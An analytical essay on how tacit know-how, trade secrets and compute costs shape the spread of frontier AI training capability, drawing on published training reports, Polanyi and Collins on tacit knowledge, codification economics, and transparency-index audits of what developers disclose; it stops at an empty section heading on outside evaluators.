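# Codified methods and tacit know-how in the spread of frontier AI capabilities

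## What must be known to build a frontier model

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time, and only a few companies make them. Other companies, governments and research groups want to build them too, and how soon they can depends partly on money and chips and partly on knowledge. Some of that knowledge is in papers and public code, some is in company files, and some exists only in the people who have trained models before. Diffusion is the spread of a capability, or of the means to build it, from its first developer to others. It is hard to judge how much unwritten skill slows diffusion, because outsiders see the finished model and little of the work behind it.

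### The stages of development

Two companies have described that work in unusual detail. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) covers SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Beam, which has 501 billion. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Small and frontier models go through much the same stages, but frontier models cost far more to build.

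The first stage is gathering and filtering data. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Beam's main training run used 23.8 trillion of them. Reflection started from 245 billion web pages, and deleting exact copies left 97 billion documents. It then took the English, mathematical, scientific and code portions, about 111 trillion tokens, and cut them to 9.7 trillion by deleting near-copies, applying simple rules and then using small trained classifiers that score quality. Reflection calculated that the field's standard rules for spotting bad web pages would have removed 80–88% of the technical web text it ended up keeping, so it sorted pages by subject first and filtered each subject separately. Developers must then choose the proportions of each kind of text. Reflection gave code about 35% of the mixture, which meant showing the model each piece of code 2.3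 times on average.

Developers must also choose an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns tokens into a prediction, and an objective, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Most current language models are variants of the transformer, a 2017 design, so developers mostly choose a variant and a size. Beam is a "mixture of experts": most of its layers hold 256 separate blocks, and the model uses 8 of them for any given token. Only 23.4 billion parameters are active at a time, which makes the model cheaper to run. Hardware also affects these choices. Reflection halved the width of one component after finding a correctness bug in the software that computed the wider version on its new chips.

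The objective is mainly the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. For each token in the training text, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training lowers the average. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the right token and one bit if it gave that token a probability of one half. Reflection added small extra terms, one of which penalizes the model for sending too many tokens to the same few experts. It had to decide how heavily to weight these terms, and it switched them off in a later phase because they were hindering specialization.

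Nobody wants to build the full model several times to compare designs, so developers compare small ones. The usual test is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. The yardstick is compute, the amount of calculation, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP) and approximate as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For Beam that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reflection tried each proposed change on a ladder of models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. To the unchanged recipe it fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from compute: *L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*. When a changed model reached some loss, the formula gave the compute that the old recipe would have needed to get there, and Reflection divided that figure by the compute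 the changed model had really used. A ratio of 1.10 means that the old recipe would have needed 10% more calculation. Reflection treated anything within 5% as noise. The procedure is easy to state, but people still had to pick which changes deserved a test, and how small a test model could be before its results misled them. (Below half a billion active parameters, Reflection learned little.)

Pretraining comes next. It is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation. The run broke off and recovered 103 times. It typically resumed within ten minutes but needed another half hour or so to get back to 90% of full speed, and 19 times it crashed again before getting there. Developers have to judge whether a sudden jump in the loss will settle by itself, whether to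 go back to a saved copy, and whether to give up on the run. Hugging Face abandoned one run a trillion tokens in because SmolLM3 was scoring worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same point. Keeping a run going is a job in its own right, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Lübbering, Rutmann and colleagues, 2026) credits four people with work that includes "stability analysis, emergency debugging, framework bug fixes".

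A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), an account of a small Tamil model, defines as further training on example conversations with the loss counted only on the assistant's replies. Preference tuning may follow, using judgments of which of two answers is better, and then reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks that software can score and training reinforces what scored well. RL is now a major part of training. Beam's took about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, roughly twice the chip time of its pretraining. Developers must choose the examples and tasks, and make sure that a high score means good work. Hugging Face once fine-tuned a small model on a dataset that seemed excellent, but found when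 chatting with the model that it answered "How are you?" with equations.

Evaluation continues throughout development. Developers choose the tests that will guide every other decision, and they have to keep the test questions out of the training data. Reflection dropped any document that contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in a test item. Hugging Face says it mistakenly began post-training before several of its tests were ready. The last step is serving, which means running the finished model for users at a tolerable speed and cost. Reflection stored Beam's parameters at lower numerical precision and trained a second, much smaller model to draft several tokens ahead for Beam to check. Serving costs also depend heavily on the architecture, which developers choose at the start.

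### Four conditions of knowledge

The knowledge needed at these stages can be published, withheld, tacit, or public but too expensive to use. Published and withheld knowledge are both codified, meaning that someone has written them down so that a competent stranger can use them. Published knowledge, such as a paper, a formula or working code, is open to anyone, while a firm keeps withheld knowledge from outsiders. For example, Reflection reports that it extracts text from web pages with a "proprietary parser" that preserves mathematics and code. Competitors learn from this that such a tool is possible and worth having, but they do not get the tool. Tacit knowledge, or know-how, is skill and judgment that people have not put into words, or cannot. Philosophers and sociologists have long disputed how much of it cannot be put into words. Knowledge is public but too expensive to use when the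 instructions are complete but the reader lacks the chips or data to follow them. This depends on the reader, since a test that would exhaust a university's budget may be routine for a large company.

One setting, the learning rate, can be in all four. During training, a computer repeatedly takes a batch of text, works out which direction to nudge each parameter to lower the loss, and makes the nudge, many thousands of times in all. The learning rate sets the size of the nudge. The new parameters are *W* − *ηU*, where *W* is the old parameters, *U* the direction and *η* the learning rate. If the rate is too low, training is slow and wastes compute. If it is too high, each step overshoots and the loss may rise sharply and never recover. When Hugging Face tried four rates on a model with a billion parameters, training at the highest, 0.05, failed almost at once, while training at the lowest,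 0.0001, was stable but slow. Developers also vary the rate within a run, raising it from zero at the start and lowering it toward the end.

Anyone can look up a formula for the peak rate. The one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* is

*η* = *C* · *N*^(−*α*) · *D*^(−*β*) · *B*^*γ*,

where *N* and *D* are again parameters and tokens, *B* is the size of the batch and *C* here is a fitted constant. Reflection took *β* = 0.32 and *γ* = 0.5 from earlier papers, and it fitted the other terms to its own test runs. With these values, doubling the training text lowers the recommended rate by about a fifth, and quadrupling the batch doubles it. In *Predictable Scale* (2025), a research team derived a rule of the same general kind. Among its experiments were 120 models trained from scratch with different combinations of learning rate and batch size, to find where the best combination lay. Reflection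 even printed the peak value it used, about 7.6 × 10⁻⁴. Publication is no guarantee of truth, of course: *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) re-examines the power-law form that most of these formulas assume.

Hugging Face writes that frontier laboratories often keep their optimizer recipes secret. The optimizer is the rule that computes each update to a model's weights. Outsiders can try to estimate the missing settings. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) fits a formula for the learning rate to test runs with four model sizes and six learning rates, then checks it against Kimi K2, a large Chinese model whose settings are public. The formula gave about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, while the actual learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴. The report calls the comparison only suggestive, because Kimi K2 differs from the Laguna models in its optimizer and data, among other things.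 But if Kimi K2's learning rate had been private, an outsider using this formula would have had no way of knowing that the estimate was 75% too high.

Engineers use tacit know-how when they look at a loss curve, the plot of loss against training steps, and sense that something is wrong. Google's online machine learning course warns that loss curves are "often challenging to interpret" and tells learners to use their intuition. When a Hugging Face team replaced the software that feeds text to its model, the curve looked noisier than before. This reminded some of them of a bug from years earlier, in which the order of the text had not been random enough. They checked, though no manual had told them to, and found that the new software read long documents straight through, so one bad file could fill a whole batch. Such intuition can be wrong (the curve of the run that Hugging Face gave up on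 had looked fine), and parts of it do get written down. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, collect annotated curves from real runs, including attempts at a model with 104 billion parameters. More recently, *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* traces some of the sudden jumps in loss that engineers see to a mechanism inside a widely used optimizer.

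The fourth condition concerns the cost of the decisive test. To find the best learning rate for a model of Beam's size, a developer would train it in full at several rates and compare the results. The method is no secret, but each run would take 6,144 GPUs for three weeks, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours, and trying six rates would take over 19 million. Tuning at scale is "extremely costly", according to *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025), since a single run can last weeks or months. Developers therefore extrapolate from shorter runs. Hugging Face compared rates for SmolLM3 on runs of 100 billion tokens, under 1% of the final length, and picked 2 × 10⁻⁴. A rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ had done slightly better, but the team feared that it would become unstable over a long run, a judgment based on experience because full-length tests were too expensive.

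The distinction matters because rivals overcome secrecy, lack of skill and expense in different ways. A secret value such as "two times ten to the minus four" fits in a text message, and the recipient then knows it as well as the sender does. A rival can only get a feel for when a curve looks wrong by hiring someone who has it or by training models until its own staff develop it. Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. A rival overcomes expense with money and chips. Better security protects secrets but does little about skill, while restrictions on chips make experiments more expensive and also give rivals fewer chances to practice.

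### Telling the conditions apart

When a group follows a published recipe and ends up with a worse model, outsiders can't tell from the model whether the group lacked a secret, a skill or enough GPUs. It is also hard to tell why a paper leaves something out. Tunstall says in the abstract of a CERN lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that really mattered never reach the final paper. Some of those decisions are trade secrets, and others are left out because nobody thought they were worth describing or could have described them in writing.

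Theories of skill and writing predict which knowledge will resist codification and how it will spread. Audits of disclosure directly measure what developers have published. The criteria in *What Carries Forward* (2026), for example, include whether a developer lists its data-processing methods, gives the purpose of each and explains how it carries each one out. An audit can establish that an explanation is missing, but not whether the developer withheld it or never wrote it.

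Controlled experiments can show how much an unreported detail matters by measuring how much changing it affects the model. The larger the effect, the more a developer loses by not knowing the detail. Experiments on scaling formulas and data recipes also test whether published knowledge is correct and whether it holds outside the conditions in which it was first found. But researchers can mostly afford to train only small models, so the relevance of their results to frontier models depends on how well those results hold at larger scale.

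Training logs and candid project reports come closest to showing know-how in use, because they record what people did when something broke and how long the repair took. But they come from teams that chose to publish, and the strongest firms have the least reason to. Open-source software shows how much skill has already been built into tools, since a good training library contains fixes for failures that its users will never encounter. Released weights provide the finished capability with much of the recipe missing. The more outsiders can recover from the weights, the less protection a firm gets from withholding the recipe.

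Researchers can study whether capability follows engineers from one firm to another, but engineers who move take secrets as well as skills, so it is hard to tell which of the two mattered. Historical cases in which states tried to copy a demanding technology from documents cover longer periods, but each requires an argument that building that technology resembles training a model.

Tests of AI agents are the newest kind of evidence. An agent has been trained on much of the published literature but has never worked beside an experienced engineer, so giving it a paper, some GPUs and a deadline comes close to measuring how much can be done from the written record alone. An agent that fails may just be a weak engineer. One that succeeds either found everything it needed in writing or worked out the rest by trial and error. If agents can routinely do the latter, a rival can use compute to acquire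 know-how.

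## Theories of tacit and written knowledge

The argument over how much of a skill people can put into words goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his standard examples was riding a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that he could say he knew how to ride one but not how he kept his balance.

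Polanyi thought that people cannot fully describe their skills, even when they try. Someone driving in a nail attends to the nail and relies on the feel of the hammer in the palm without attending to it. Polanyi argued that people can describe what they attend to but are unsure or ignorant of what they only rely on. Shifting attention to what they rely on spoils the performance, as when a pianist starts thinking about his fingers and falters. He concluded that when nobody can specify an art, a master can pass it to an apprentice only by example.

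One of his examples also supports the opposite view. Swimmers stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, and most of them don't know they do it. But somebody noticed, and the rule can be stated in half a sentence. Reading it won't teach anyone to swim, but the example shows that an observer can describe a skill that is tacit for everyone who has it.

### The laser that nobody could build from papers

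In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for the same thing in a laboratory science by following the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory had one running in 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of classification. The hard part was passing an even electrical discharge through the gas without sparks. The device was small, the parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed all of them, and later the North American laboratories that had helped them. Success was easy to judge by whether the laser worked.

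Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved someone moving for a long period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

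Collins's interviews support several explanations for these difficulties besides tacit knowledge. One is secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contains enough to prove that you have done the thing and never enough to let others do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In other cases the builders did not know what mattered. One laboratory handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found the machining impossible, but a third succeeded completely with electrodes filed roughly from templates, as did an American group with lengths of aluminum banister rail. Collins estimated that the misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

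A third kind of obstacle is closer to what Polanyi had in mind. Collins told Physics Today, in a *Q&A*, that anyone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The connecting lead was then too long, and its high inductance made the laser fail. The diagram was correct, but it did not indicate that the lead had to be short, because circuit diagrams do not show distances.

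Collins admitted that the case suited his thesis unusually well, since the field was new and the work was manual. He also did not claim that documents could never be enough. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, and its American readers began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Knowledge spread more slowly in the case of sapphire crystals. Russian physicists had measured their quality factor, which describes how slowly a vibration dies away, but Western laboratories did not manage to repeat the measurement until 1999, some 20 years later. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

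In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe, and he expects it to become explicit when someone makes the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and he expects machines to reproduce it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals pick it up by living in it. He regards only this kind as a real mystery. Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* quotes his illustration that balancing on a bicycle is somatic, but riding in traffic is collective, because it depends on conventions that other road users share and nobody has listed. In this scheme, the position of the capacitor was relational knowledge, because the instruction "keep the lead short" was enough once somebody had noticed it.

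### Writing things down as an investment

The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that much of what people call tacit knowledge could be written down but isn't, because the cost exceeds the return. They added that a group may have a shared "codebook", the manuals and vocabulary its members learned from, and know it so well that no one ever opens it. A visitor who sees them working without instructions can then wrongly conclude that none exist.

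Codifying knowledge involves much more than writing it down. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, divided the work into building a model of the activity, creating a language for it and writing the message. In AI training, somebody had to recognize loss spikes as a distinct kind of event and name them before a manual could explain how to handle them. Cowan and Foray also held that new technology was generally making all three parts of the work cheaper.

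The decision comes down to a comparison. Let *W* be the cost of writing a recipe, *n* the number of times colleagues will use it, *s* the saving each time, *p* the chance that rivals get to read it, and *L* the loss if they do. A firm gains from writing when

*n* × *s* > *W* + *p* × *L*.

Suppose an engineer knows how to rescue a training run from a particular failure. Writing a usable guide would take 40 hours, and the firm would save 10 hours for each colleague who learned from the guide instead of the engineer. If leaks are no concern, the guide breaks even at four readers. A team expecting three newcomers would leave the knowledge in the engineer's head, while a team expecting twenty would write the guide and save a net 160 hours. Now suppose the guide has a 5% chance of leaking, and a leak would harm the firm as much as losing 2,000 hours of work. The expected loss is 100 hours, which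 raises the break-even point to 14 readers. The larger team would still write the guide but would have good reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would make the 2,000-hour loss certain and raise the break-even point to 204 readers within the firm. The same knowledge can therefore be tacit in a small team and written down but withheld in a large one. A firm is likely to publish it only if disclosure would do the firm little harm, or if the firm gains when outsiders adopt its methods.

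If the twenty newcomers arrive over two years but the method is obsolete in three months, only two or three of them will need the guide, so a fast-moving field will leave a lot unwritten even when none of it is hard to put into words. If better tools cut the writing time from 40 hours to 4, a single reader is enough to justify writing the guide when there is no risk of leaks. When there is a risk, the number of readers needed only falls from 14 to about 10, and publishing is nearly as unattractive as before. Better tools should therefore turn tacit knowledge into withheld knowledge much faster than they turn either into published knowledge.

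*"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, by the innovation scholar Eric von Hippel (1994), defines the stickiness of information as the extra spending needed to move it to a given place in a form that a given person can use. Tacitness makes information sticky, but so do volume, an unskilled recipient and an owner who charges for access. An advantage of this definition is that researchers can measure stickiness. Von Hippel cites a study by the economist David Teece of 26 international technology transfers, in which passing on the know-how took between 2% and 59% of project costs and averaged 19%, even though both sides were cooperating. Those figures exclude the knowledge built into equipment, blueprints and specifications. The drawback of the definition is that a single figure combines the effects of secrecy, skill and quantity.

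Von Hippel also explained why firms put more effort into "unsticking" information that more people will reuse. Every customer who wanted a custom chip needed to know about the manufacturer's fabrication process, but the details of each customer's application mattered only to that customer. The incentive to unstick knowledge that *n* people would reuse was therefore *n* times greater, so manufacturers put the fabrication rules into design software and left the application-specific work to customers. By the same logic, AI engineers can be expected to build the know-how that every training team needs into shared tools long before anyone documents the quirks of a single cluster.

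### Why the same paper is worth more to some readers

The loss *L* also depends on who reads the recipe. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the term for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it, and argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In an experiment they cite, students who had learned the programming language Pascal picked up a second language, Lisp, much more effectively than students who started with Lisp. A firm's research therefore produces new results and also helps the firm understand other people's. The harder the outside knowledge is to learn, the more the firm's own research matters.

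Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that hiring experts may not be enough for a rival to catch up, because much of what makes experts productive is specific to the firm, such as its routines and its problems. They point to evidence of considerable delays before new technical staff are fully useful. They also describe "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to see which developments matter. It then does not invest when it should, and returning becomes increasingly expensive. This implies that some latecomers won't notice they are behind.

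The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that technical knowledge comes from experience. Growth theorists of his day treated technical progress as a trend that simply happened, which he called "a confession of ignorance" in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1971, first published in 1962). He was struck by a finding from aircraft factories that the labor needed to build the *N*th airframe fell in proportion to *N*^(−1/3), so each doubling of output cut the labor for an airframe by about a fifth. Geanakoplos recounts this finding in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, along with the conclusion Arrow drew from psychology, that people learn by solving new problems and not by repeating old ones.

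A learning curve of this kind does not prove that the knowledge is tacit, because hours fall both when workers become more skilled and when someone improves the tools or the written procedure. Cohen and Levinthal warn that doing more of the same makes a firm better at what it already does but can narrow what it is able to learn next. Hugging Face advises training models often, which fits Arrow's theory as long as each model presents some new difficulty.

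### Whether software leaves anything untellable

Collins's laser builders filed metal by hand, whereas a training run is a program. Its code, data and settings determine the result, apart from small variations due to hardware, and an engineer can send all of them to another engineer to run. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up, but copying a program is routine and requires hardly any somatic knowledge. Training runs can still have faults like the capacitor lead. For example, Reflection narrowed one of Beam's components because of a bug that appeared on its new chips. But an engineer who finds such a fault can report it in a sentence.

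Polanyi held that even seeing a good problem takes foreknowledge that nobody can state. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, replied in 1976 that such judgment is unnecessary, because it is enough to generate candidate solutions and have a test that recognizes the right ones. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) retell the exchange in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* and think that recent AI mathematics supports half of Simon's case. Programs have settled open conjectures by proposing proofs that a checker accepts or rejects. But Simon also expected that people could write down rules to guide the search, and the strongest systems rely instead on learned preferences that nobody can state. Chuma and colleagues therefore think that the test has moved the tacit part of the work without removing it.

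Model training also has a test, the loss, and a list of candidate settings can serve as the generator, so a team with unlimited chips could try every setting and would need no tacit know-how. Full-length trials are too expensive for that, so much of the know-how in this field is a way to save compute. A rival with less of either know-how or compute needs more of the other.

The argument that some know-how can't be codified rests on what code leaves out. A configuration file records decisions but not the reasons for them, so it shows how to reproduce the last model but not how to choose settings for a larger one. Writing down the reasons helps, but the reader must still interpret them. According to *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, the historian Paul Duguid raised this objection against Cowan and his colleagues, arguing that reading a codebook requires another codebook,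 and so on without end. Collins had made a similar point with algebra. A teacher can state the rules for solving an equation in a week, but no list covers every correct use of the letter *x*. Some tacit knowledge may also be collective. Chuma and colleagues cite work by Collins and Thorne, who argue that scientists rely on talk within small expert groups to judge which papers to take seriously. Researchers make the same sort of judgment when they choose which published training trick to try.

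The regress shows only that no document can teach a reader who knows nothing, which is a reason to specify the reader. A competent engineer already has most of the codebooks, and universities and public code supply many of them. The case against irreducibly tacit knowledge is therefore much stronger for rebuilding an existing model from complete records, but the question is still open for deciding what to try next. Engineers have judgment that they have not written down, which fits Collins's account of collective knowledge and Cowan's account of knowledge that no one has been paid to write down equally well. A rival waiting to learn that judgment lacks it in either case, though greater rewards for writing would lead engineers to record only the kind Cowan describes.

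### What the theories predict

If the economists are right, the tacit share of any particular task should shrink as its tools mature. *Economics of knowledge codification* (Steinmueller, 2022) treats the boundary between tacit and codified knowledge as something that innovation moves. Fixes for common training failures should appear in shared libraries, and newcomers should stop making the old mistakes. Collins would expect the same of relational knowledge, so this alone cannot settle the dispute. A better test is whether a team with complete documentation, good tools and enough money still fails until someone experienced joins. Tacit know-how may also keep appearing at the newest stages of development while it disappears from the older ones, so the total need not fall.

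Polanyi and Collins predict that know-how that remains tacit will spread mainly through people. Capability should therefore spread when engineers change employers, and advisers who have read everything but never trained a model should be of little help. The prediction would be weakened if outsiders matched a strong model from papers and code, without hiring anyone who had trained one. Whether AI agents count as such outsiders depends on how much know-how they absorbed in training. Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies that a newly released recipe will help experienced teams most, and that a company that gives up pretraining will struggle to resume it. Arrow's theory implies that a team's skill will correlate more closely with the number of new problems it has solved than with the compute it has used.

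The cost comparison implies that firms will document more for their own staff as writing gets cheaper, but that what they publish will depend mostly on how much they fear their rivals. The firms furthest ahead have the most to lose, so they should publish the least.

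## Audits of what developers publish

OpenAI disclosed less with each generation of its models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It never released the training text for GPT-2, but it explained how it had gathered the text, and it made the model's weights public by the end of 2019, the year it announced the model. It did not release the weights of GPT-3 in 2020. The GPT-3 paper still gave the number of parameters, the share of each data source, the compute and the learning rate, although OpenAI identified two of the sources only as "Books1" and "Books2". In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety.

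*What Carries Forward* summarizes a 2024 study by Xu and Mustafaraj, which found that OpenAI's documents described its models' limitations and uses more clearly over time but became more opaque about how the models were developed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) shows the same split. GPT-4 earned every available point for disclosing its capabilities, which customers want to know about, and 80% of the points for its usage policy. It earned only 20% for data and 14% for compute, which competitors would want to know about to build a similar model.

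### Scoring companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each. Of the questions, 34 cover what went into the model (data, compute, methods, cost), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

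Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Most of the drop comes from a change in the list of companies. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored between 14 and 32, while the nine companies in both editions went from about 55 to 49. That smaller drop is hard to interpret, because the researchers made many questions stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. Participation also fell, with 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreeing to submit a report and 30% in 2025.

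Individual answers are better evidence of growing secrecy than the average. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens with 6 × 10²³ FLOP. It gave neither figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

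Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute, and the use and effects of their models. On average they earned 15% of the points for the properties of their data (its size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can inspect or rebuild it), and eight of the 13 earned none. They averaged 26% for compute and 31% for how they acquired data, compared with 69% for their acceptable-use policies. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed how much compute they used for the final training run.

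These results only partly support the idea that firms with the most to lose publish the least. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for what went into the model, and Wan and colleagues found that developers were most opaque about the models that probably took the most compute. But Mistral and Midjourney, which were not ahead of those three, earned none of these points, and IBM earned all 34. IBM even published a budget for its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which cost about $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for hyperparameter searches, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for post-training. Competitors can learn from this that IBM spent as much on finding good settings as on the final pretraining run.

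### Why the answers are missing

Some companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called the information proprietary on 27 of the 100 questions, roughly half of those on which it earned no point. Google declined to answer 30 and sometimes gave more specific reasons. It argued, for example, that a compute figure, combined with the number of parameters, would help competitors work out its approach. Anyone who knows the compute and the number of active parameters can indeed use the 6 × *N* × *D* formula to estimate the number of training tokens. These refusals are the clearest evidence in the audits that knowledge is withheld rather than tacit, because a company must have a number to keep it confidential.

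Other information was missing because no one had asked companies for it. In 2024 the researchers first asked companies to write their own reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Much of what had been missing in 2023 was therefore neither tacit nor a closely guarded secret. Asking seems to have had a similar effect in 2025, when seven companies wrote their own reports and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. On 59% of the questions about what went into the model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. The companies that declined may already have been more secretive, so the effect of asking is probably smaller than this figure suggests.

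### Scoring releases

The Index covers one flagship model per company. *What Carries Forward*, published in October 2026, audits individual releases, and only their pretraining. Two researchers applied 24 of the Index's questions to 41 entries from 17 model families, where an entry is a release or a group of variants that share documentation. The study classes 27 entries as open-weight and the other 14 as fully open, meaning there is substantial access to the training code and to the data or the information needed to rebuild it. ChatGPT scored the entries first, and both researchers then checked every score against the documents.

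The fully open entries scored between 14 and 18 out of 24 and averaged 16.07. The open-weight entries scored between 1 and 10 and averaged 5.19. The table shows how many entries met each of the criteria most relevant to building a model.

| Disclosure | Open-weight (27) | Fully open (14) | All (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of training | 27 | 14 | 41 |
| Training objectives | 23 | 14 | 37 |
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 | 37 |
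| Purpose of each data-processing method | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Full list of data-processing methods | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| How the developer carries out each method | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Type and number of chips | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Compute provider | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Models from which this one derives | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Training code | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the data | 0 | 14 | 14 |
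| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Proportions by subject | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Proportions by language | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Compute for the final run | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Duration of the final run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Outside access to the data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Developers of open-weight models usually state how much data they used but rarely what was in it. About half explain why they process the data as they do, and fewer than a quarter explain how. The details they leave out are the ones a competitor would most want, and later sections cover how much those details affect results.

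The gap between the two groups exists partly by definition, since releasing code and data puts a model in the fully open group and also earns points. About a third of the gap comes from four questions on user data and licensed data, which a developer can answer by stating that it used none. Thirteen of the 14 fully open entries earned the point for describing what the developer paid for licensed data, and presumably most of those developers paid nothing.

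The researchers also compared each release with its predecessor. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Scores for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Meta's report on the first Llama model gave the exact mixture of its training text, with 67% from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), 15% from a filtered dataset called C4, and 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books. For Llama 2, Meta described its data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1 it again explained its filtering in detail but still did not list its sources. The researchers credited earlier documentation only if the developer stated that it still applied, so a developer that changed nothing could lose points by not saying so. A lower score therefore does not prove that a developer took anything down or kept more secret.

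The sample makes disclosure look more common than it is. Nearly every entry needed a technical report to qualify, and all of them had to be base models that outsiders could use, which rules out the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers described the training stages of all 41 entries, whereas only about half of the companies in the Index described theirs.

### What a point is worth to a competitor

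The Index was designed to make companies accountable to the public, and a competitor would have written different questions. None of the 100 covers the learning rate, the optimizer settings, the experiments that failed or the reasons for choosing one design over another. A company could get full marks without revealing any of these except through its released code, which need not match what it uses internally. The questions also count equally, so describing how a web crawler lets sites opt out earns as many points as disclosing the training compute.

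A point does not mean that a competitor could act on the disclosure. Every entry in *What Carries Forward* earned the point for describing its training stages, but knowing that a model had one stage of pretraining hardly helps anyone build another model. A disclosure that scored zero can still be useful. Meta reported a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1, which is all a competitor would need for planning, but it got no credit because it did not explain how it measured the figure. It also gave the proportions of general text, mathematics and reasoning, code, and multilingual text, but the researchers judged those categories too broad. No entry earned the point for outside access to data, apparently not even those whose data anyone can download, because the developer has to name an independent party that has the data.

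Open weights also complicate the scores, because some information comes with the files whether or not the developer writes it down. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with a full account of its architecture and enough code to run it. With a closed product, outsiders can't tell whether good results come from the model or from hidden instructions, search tools and filters around it. The scores therefore understate what competitors know about open-weight models relative to closed ones.

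The criteria do not cover tacit knowledge. An auditor would need to watch the team at work to learn, for example, how it decided that a filter was too strict. A developer's score therefore does not show how important such judgment was.

### The dispute over outside evaluators

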